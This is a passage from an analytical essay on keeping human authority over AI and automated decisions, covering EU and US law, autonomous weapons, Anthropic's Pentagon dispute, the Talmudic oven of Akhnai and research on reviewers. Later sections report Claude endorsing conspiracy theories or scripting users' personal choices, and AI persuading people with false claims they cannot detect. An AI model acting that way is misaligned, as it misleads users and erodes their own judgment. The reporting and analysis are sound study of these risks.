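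Europe's data-protection bodies objected to some of the proposed changes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clarification that would make the changes "meaningful and legally sound". They supported clearer exceptions but, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, wanted to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court had recognised.

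Member states seem to have agreed with the critics. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The federations were still asking for the change in June. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. Two summaries of that position, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), list many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Member states most likely left the article unchanged, although summaries can miss a small change.

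They were more permissive about the data that AI companies may use. The privacy group noyb warns, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, that the Council's text would presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, without requiring consent. Parliament must still adopt its position before negotiations begin. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones. As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording.

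### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For some biometric identification systems, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

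Most of Article 14 is about supervising a system, not individual decisions. An employer could comply while software ranked thousands of applicants and a trained employee watched for faults, although Article 22 might still apply to the rejections. The duty therefore protects people's ability to intervene more than their role as decision-makers. National market-surveillance authorities will enforce the duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

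The AI part of the Omnibus delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties shortly before the first of them were due to start. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reported that Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The changes became law in July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

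The official reason was that companies need technical standards before they can comply. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* also describes stronger pressures, including lobbying by the Trump administration and complaints from businesses about competing with American and Asian rivals. Civil-society groups replied that weaker protection would harm workers and strengthen the large American AI companies.

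The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A delay of 12 or 16 months therefore leaves more systems exempt, and by the time the duties begin, employers will have reorganised work around some of them.

### New limits in American states

Several US states have instead added limits. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed doctors and other qualified clinicians to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Health insurers may use AI, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. The clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances. The state's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce the rule.

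Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Illinois limited AI therapy in August 2025, and Nevada restricted it the same year. A licensed therapist in Illinois may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

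In September 2026, California enacted a law limiting firing decisions that AI makes alone. As with "solely" in Article 22, a manager's signature may be enough to satisfy such a limit. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 as too broad, would have addressed this. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they relied on one primarily, a human reviewer would have had to look at other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation.

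California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. From January 2027, businesses that automate significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit, will have to notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. These duties apply unless a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the regulations.

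Therapists and health insurers need a state's permission to work there, so a state law can bind nearly all competitors at once, which should help the state limits last. It should also help that the insurance laws cost little to follow, since they let AI approve any amount of care and require a doctor only for denials. But the state limits face a federal threat. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of them would hold back American companies.

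### A signature or a judgment

Governments have mostly loosened or delayed broad limits and added narrow ones. Britain loosened a ban that covered every kind of significant decision, and the EU postponed broad duties, both in the name of economic growth. States added limits for particular professions and kinds of harm. Article 22 is the main exception, since it is broad and has so far survived. These are a handful of laws from a few years, so they support the earlier argument about cheap, narrow and shared limits but do not prove it.

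| Law | What it requires | Is a bare signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | No solely automated decision, apart from three exceptions | No, if an outside score almost always decides the outcome; less clear for a company's own software |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Safeguards if there is no meaningful human involvement | No, but ordinary data then needs safeguards, not a human decision |
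| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | People can oversee and override the system | Usually nobody has to sign individual decisions |
| California, health insurance | A clinician decides medical necessity | No, the clinician must consider the individual patient |
| Arizona, health insurance | Independent medical judgment on each denial | No |
| Illinois, therapy | A therapist reviews and approves AI treatment plans | Unclear, because approval can be quick |
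| California, privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Notice and often an opt-out, unless a capable person analyses the output | No |

If a law requires a doctor to sign each denial but not to judge it, an insurer can comply and save nearly all the expense of a real review. Suppose an insurer handles a million requests a year and denies 7% of them. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each denial, the insurer needs about seven full-time doctors. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of software, an account that Cigna disputed. At that speed, one doctor could sign all 70,000 denials in about 23 hours.

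Regulators can check whether human reviewers exercise judgment by auditing their decisions or their working conditions. Decisions are easier to audit, but if reviewers nearly always agree with the software, they could be careless or the software could be good. Rules about time, training and authority avoid that ambiguity, but a company can document all three while giving its staff reasons to hurry. An inspector could learn more by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would work even if the software were nearly perfect, because the inspector would supply the errors. It would need strict safeguards, since an error that the reviewers missed could deny a real patient treatment unless the inspector withdrew it in time.

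## Limits on lethal decisions by machines

Nobody can reverse a missile strike, whereas an insurer can reverse a wrongly denied claim if somebody notices in time. The case for reserving decisions to kill for people is therefore one of the strongest, but the limit is also one of the hardest to keep, because an army that refuses to delegate risks losing a war.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone isn't an autonomous weapon if its pilot makes every targeting decision, even if it uses AI for other tasks, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

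### Could a machine obey the laws of war better?

The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually follow these rules better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified the people it faces. It doesn't act out of panic or revenge, and it could report crimes that soldiers would hide. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

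Arkin didn't claim that robots were ready, but he preferred a moratorium to a ban. His position therefore makes delegation depend on how well robots perform. If he is right about what robots could do, a permanent ban would eventually lead to the deaths of civilians whom a machine would have spared.

A test of that kind is harder to design for weapons than for prescriptions. Suppose a drone searches a town of 990 civilians and 10 fighters, and its software classifies both groups correctly 99% of the time. It would flag about 10 fighters and 10 civilians, so about half of its targets would be civilians.

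A machine that passes the test can still kill more civilians if it leads to more attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 3% of attacks and a machine does so in 1%. If the machine's low cost leads an army to launch 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, civilian deaths rise from 30 to 100. An enemy will also look for ways to fool the software, so test results from before a war may not predict how it performs during one.

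Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic replied to this line of argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012). They imagined a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might understand what was happening, while a robot might mistake all three for attackers. This objection weakens as machines get better at interpreting such scenes.

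Their later report, *Mind the Gap* (2015), makes an objection that doesn't weaken in the same way. Nobody can punish a robot, and a commander is generally guilty of a subordinate's war crime only if he knew or should have known about it. A more accurate robot makes fewer mistakes, but there may still be nobody to hold responsible for them. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by making whoever activates a weapon liable for everything it does, but that seems unfair to a commander who couldn't have foreseen the mistake. Human soldiers often escape punishment too. The accountability argument therefore supports changing liability law at least as much as a ban.

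The Holy See under Pope Leo XIV refuses to entrust lethal decisions to machines, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier and a general answers for every mistake it does make.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, proposes a narrower limit, a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the others. Its legal director, Cordula Droege, called machines targeting human beings a moral line nobody should cross, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). A system that shoots down incoming missiles would stay legal. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a drone that attacks trucks, because most trucks have drivers.

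### The American rule

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and in 2018 American diplomats said that no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks in a particular valley for an hour may have exercised enough judgment.

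The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive is closer to a rule that allows delegation once officials judge that a weapon performs well enough than to a fixed limit. The Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval.

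### Jamming and speed

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Pilots often lose the connection in the last stretch of the flight, when steering matters most. Manufacturers responded with "last-mile" guidance, in which software takes over the final approach. Qubit calls these drones semi-autonomous. Typically, the pilot chooses the target while the link works and the software then tracks it, so a person still decides what to attack.

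Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones an army needs for each hit from almost seven to fewer than one and a half. These figures are estimates from people involved in the war, not results of controlled tests, but an army would find even half that improvement hard to refuse.

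An enemy can use jammers to make an army's drone pilots less effective, which raises what the army loses by keeping the pilots in control. Clinics also compete while deciding how much to delegate to AI, but a clinic can't make its rivals' doctors worse at their jobs.

Armies can sometimes overcome jamming without delegating decisions to machines, however. Both sides also fly drones that unspool a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot stays in control to the end. The cable adds weight and limits range.

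It is difficult to know how much further delegation has gone because, as Anews points out, public information doesn't always establish what part people played in a particular attack. Activists say that drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but aren't widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). An often-cited early case comes from a 2021 UN report on Libya, which described drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator but didn't establish that any of them had killed someone on its own.

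Speed is an older reason for autonomy. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 3 kilometres to a ship in ten seconds, so navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades. The directive exempts many such defensive systems from senior review if a person supervises them. Few critics oppose them, because the guns mostly shoot at objects rather than people and can't easily start a war.

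Armies can also speed up killing without autonomous weapons. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and an officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked targets independently. If the officer's account is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the practice, because a person approved every strike.

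### Thirteen years of talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a new rule. The 2021 review conference ended with an agreement to keep talking. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021).

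A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules by the time of the next review conference, in November 2026, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

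The UN talks on autonomous weapons ran through the night and ended early on 21 November. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

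The outcome is a little better than in 2021 because the experts now have the job of producing a text. But states that don't want binding rules can still block them in 2028.

American diplomats have long argued that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons can reduce civilian harm, which is close to Arkin's argument. Russia has a similar interest in avoiding new restrictions. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia dragged out the November talks to prevent stricter limits.

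Supporters could leave the consensus process and write a treaty among themselves. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Campaigners against landmines took this route in 1997 and won a ban that most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat. They had kept to the ban for years while the danger seemed remote. If the main military powers stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, its members would probably face similar pressure to leave when they felt threatened.

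### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep a limit on military use of its Claude models that the U.S. government had not adopted. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual promises, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor technically enforce them.

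In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing.

Anthropic gave different reasons for keeping its restrictions on weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A sufficiently good model would remove this stated objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law had not been written to address, a problem that a better model would make worse.

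Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be unworkable during an attack. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. Both sides therefore claimed to oppose much the same thing, but the Pentagon wouldn't commit to that position in a contract that a company could enforce.

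The Pentagon has a reasonable point about democracy. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can forbid lawful operations has unelected power over a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (2026) that such a supplier creates too much uncertainty for the military. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by buying from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

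### What the government did, and what rivals accepted

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

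Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

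Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The published terms allowed use for all lawful purposes, but ruled out using OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon writes its own policy and the directive requires only "appropriate" judgment, this wording adds little to the limits the Pentagon already sets for itself. OpenAI said it also relied on technical safeguards and on keeping its own staff involved. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called these measures "safety theater" in an internal memo. According to press reports, xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard, and Google agreed to similar terms in April.

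Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed. Acting in a personal capacity, they filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists also filed one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic, and competitors took its place almost at once. The refusal probably had little effect on what the American military can do with AI. It may have had more effect on what the public and the courts think about military use of AI, since few people had heard of the "all lawful uses" clause before.

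### Where the courts stand

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, because each law sends cases to a different court.

| | California district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to pause the designation, 8 April |
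| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Central finding | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | Building restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the law allowed. In a four-page written justification, the Pentagon had suggested that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during operations, but the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

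The appeals court was applying a broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to count as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

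For now, contractors can't use Anthropic's products for Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

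Neither court had to decide whether machines should be allowed to kill. But if the appeals ruling stands, a company that openly builds a limit into its product risks losing government contracts and defence contractors as customers, so fewer companies will probably do so.

### Why the nuclear limit has lasted

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement isn't a treaty, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. Outsiders can't verify compliance, so the evidence that the limit has held is mostly that nobody has shown a violation.

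A country would gain very little from a machine that launched nuclear weapons by itself. The United States keeps some of its missiles on submarines that an enemy can't easily find, so it could strike back after an attack and doesn't need to decide in seconds. But the possible loss is enormous. If an automatic system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be about 1 in 200.

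These payoffs also make the limit stable without collective enforcement. If China automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but automating American launch decisions too would only add a second source of accidents. Each country does better by keeping people in charge whatever the other does, which is the reverse of a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who delegated the launch would also give up his own authority, unlike the people who delegate prescription renewals, who usually give up someone else's.

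A false alarm in September 1983 is another reason for caution. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Other people might have caught the mistake if he had passed the warning on, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war, but he considered the likely size of a real attack, which the system didn't take into account.

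The limit is weaker where leaders fear that a first strike would kill them. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order a retaliatory launch if its leaders were dead. Its designers reportedly considered full automation but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, leaders would again have less time to decide, and automation would look more attractive.

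Autonomous drones have almost none of these advantages. Their battlefield gain is large and immediate, and it grows when the enemy jams radio links. A mistake kills a few people, not millions, and seldom harms the country that made it. A violation is hard to prove, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target.

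States have accepted a limit on a battlefield weapon before. In 1995, they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, when no army had yet made much use of them. But armies gave up little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep their lasers for aiming and measuring distance. A ban on machines that target people, with exceptions for missile defence, would require armies to give up more, but much less than a ban on all autonomous weapons would.

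Ukraine has as much reason as any country to want autonomous drones, yet LB.ua lists it among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. It may have expected the proposal to fail, in which case supporting it carried little risk. But its position would also make sense if the protocol bound Russia too, and Russia was one of the states that refused.

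## Keeping authority over an adviser that judges better

An army officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did in Gaza, has the right to refuse it, but that right is of little use if he knows only the software's output about the target. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how people in companies can keep formal authority while real authority passes to somebody better informed.

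### How control moves while the rights stay put

In the model, a person in charge and an adviser choose among projects that look identical until investigated. The person in charge learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the adviser with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows, she does best to approve the adviser's favourite, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The adviser therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

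| | She decides | The adviser decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.7 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.99 | 10% | 89% | 1% |

In both rows she can overrule the adviser every time, and she would comply with a law that required her signature. A fixed limit on who signs can therefore be fully obeyed while most of the control passes to the adviser.

This can happen even if she isn't lazy. Let α be the share of her best outcome that she gets, on average, when the adviser's favourite option goes ahead. In the model, the value to her of looking into the matter herself is proportional to 1 − α*e*. If α is 0.9, that is 0.37 with the weaker adviser and 0.11 with the stronger one. Looking into the matter is worth less than a third as much to her with the stronger adviser, so it makes sense for her to do less of it. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency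 also shift control towards the adviser, and both are common in most clinics.

She may well be better off. Leaving aside the effort she saves, if α is 0.9, the first row gives her 85% of the best possible result and the second gives her 90%. If the adviser's aims are further from hers and α is 0.5, the figures are 74% and 55%. She breaks even at an α of about 0.82. The model assumes that she knows α, but in practice she learns how far to trust an adviser by comparing its recommendations with her own information, which she has stopped collecting.

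One of the reasons in the model for giving up formal authority applies poorly to AI. A human adviser who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into his ideas, so she can gain by promising not to interfere. A program doesn't put in less effort because a doctor might overrule it, although its maker might invest less in improving it. Keeping the final say should therefore have less of a downside with a program than with a human adviser, and the main difficulty is knowing enough to use it.

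### What reviewers do

Laws that require human oversight assume that the overseer will notice when the machine is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world and compared that assumption with the research. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasize an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

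In the research he reviewed, people trusted algorithms both too much and too little. London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of an algorithm's errors. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical wouldn't fix the problem, because the judges were already sceptical, but of the wrong recommendations.

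Green's larger complaint is that the reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe and then takes the blame when it fails. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to win public approval before they use it. Most of his evidence predates chatbots, and a system that can explain itself might be easier to check. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, doubts this, citing a Stanford analysis in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when following the explanation took less effort than doing the task.

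Some reviewers hardly review at all. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending about a second on each, and that the company's system let them do it without opening the patient's file. This is weak evidence about the limits of human attention, because nobody was trying to pay attention.

People choose whether to consult a chatbot about their marriage, so private use is a better guide to how readily they hand over judgment voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?*, two of whose four authors worked at Anthropic, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models analyzed the conversations. One screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that Claude would leave the user with false beliefs, that the user would let it make moral judgments for them,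 and that the user would let it take over personal decisions, for example by scripting their messages.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude drafted, which they later regretted. Moderate or severe risk was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health care, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

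People mostly asked for this. In the moral cases, they asked whether they or a partner was in the wrong, and they seldom argued with the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, though ratings were well below average where people regretted what they did. A company that trained its adviser on what users like in the moment might therefore teach it to take over. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

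A model made these ratings from single conversations on one company's service, and nobody could see what the users did next. The researchers also count deference as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that aren't really their own. By that standard, a patient who always follows good advice isn't harmed, though she may have lost the ability to tell when the advice turns bad.

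### Losing the argument

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed boss is safe from her adviser because she knows what she wants. A persuasive adviser can change what she wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people and about 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them.

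Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Then 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It sent about 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up. In the last experiment, AI persuaded people to give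 an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of this wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on giving. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them, an instruction nobody would give a prescription system. But an adviser consulted on every decision doesn't need a lasting effect. A minister who talks to one each morning for 14 minutes, the median length of these conversations, gives it another chance to persuade before the previous day's effect has faded.

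### The oven of Akhnai

The Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b) tells of rabbis who refused authority to a source they accepted as more reliable than themselves. They were debating whether an oven that had been cut into sections and reassembled with sand between the pieces could become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer said it couldn't, and his colleagues disagreed. After they rejected all his arguments, he called on a carob tree to prove him right, and it jumped a hundred cubits. A stream ran backwards, and the walls of the study house began to lean. Then a voice from heaven announced that the law always agrees with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Yehoshua answered by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven."

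None of the reasons in the text involves doubting the heavenly voice. Rabbi Yirmeya explains that God already gave the Torah at Sinai, so people need not listen to heavenly voices, and that the Torah itself says to follow the majority. The sages have the authority to decide because the better judge gave it to them, and they keep it when he disagrees. God seems to accept this. According to the prophet Elijah, he laughed and said, "My children have defeated me." Rabban Gamliel, who led the sages, gives a more practical reason. When a storm threatens his ship, he tells God that he acted to keep disputes from multiplying in Israel.

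If the voice was right, the sages got the law on the oven wrong, and perhaps the law on other matters too, since it backed Rabbi Eliezer on every question. The mistake about the oven would have done modest harm, because they treated clean things as unclean and burned what he had declared pure. A mistake in the other direction would have led people to break the law without knowing it, and the same refusal to defer in a hospital could kill patients. According to the Talmud, when Rabbi Eliezer heard that the sages had banned him, a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley were ruined.

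The Talmud isn't consistent about whether to follow heavenly voices. In Eruvin 13b, a heavenly voice settles a three-year dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai in Hillel's favour, and the law follows it. Medieval commentators explained that Hillel's school already had the majority but Shammai's had the sharper minds, so the voice only removed a doubt about whether the majority should prevail.

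Maimonides turned the principle into a rule. In his code of Jewish law, a prophet who claims that God has told him what the law is on some point is a false prophet, even if he works a miracle. Elsewhere he writes that if a thousand prophets as great as Elijah read the law one way and 1,001 sages read it the other way, the law follows the sages. Prophets could still foretell famine or war, help a man find his lost donkeys, suspend a law temporarily in an emergency, and argue about the law like any other scholar.

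A medical board could treat an AI adviser the same way. It could consider any reason its members can follow and check, and give no weight to the fact that the adviser is usually right. The board would lose accuracy whenever the adviser was right for reasons nobody could follow. This approach also depends on people being able to judge an argument on its merits, and the participants who talked to the persuasive AI couldn't tell its true claims from its false ones.

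The story is also limited as a model for keeping human influence, because its rule kept authority with the sages, a small group of learned men who decided for everybody else.

### Deciding first, and deciding the goals

A board that wants to rely on its own reasoning can require people to decide before they see the AI's answer. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In research by Spatola, people whose system gave direct answers tended to rely on it more over time than people whose system supported their own thinking. When the system later gave wrong answers, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

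Colorado has given employers another reason to work this way. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November for a law that takes effect in January 2027. If an employer looks at an AI score before or during a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the reviewer considered, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. On that wording, the presumption would not apply to a recruiter who made her choice before opening the score.

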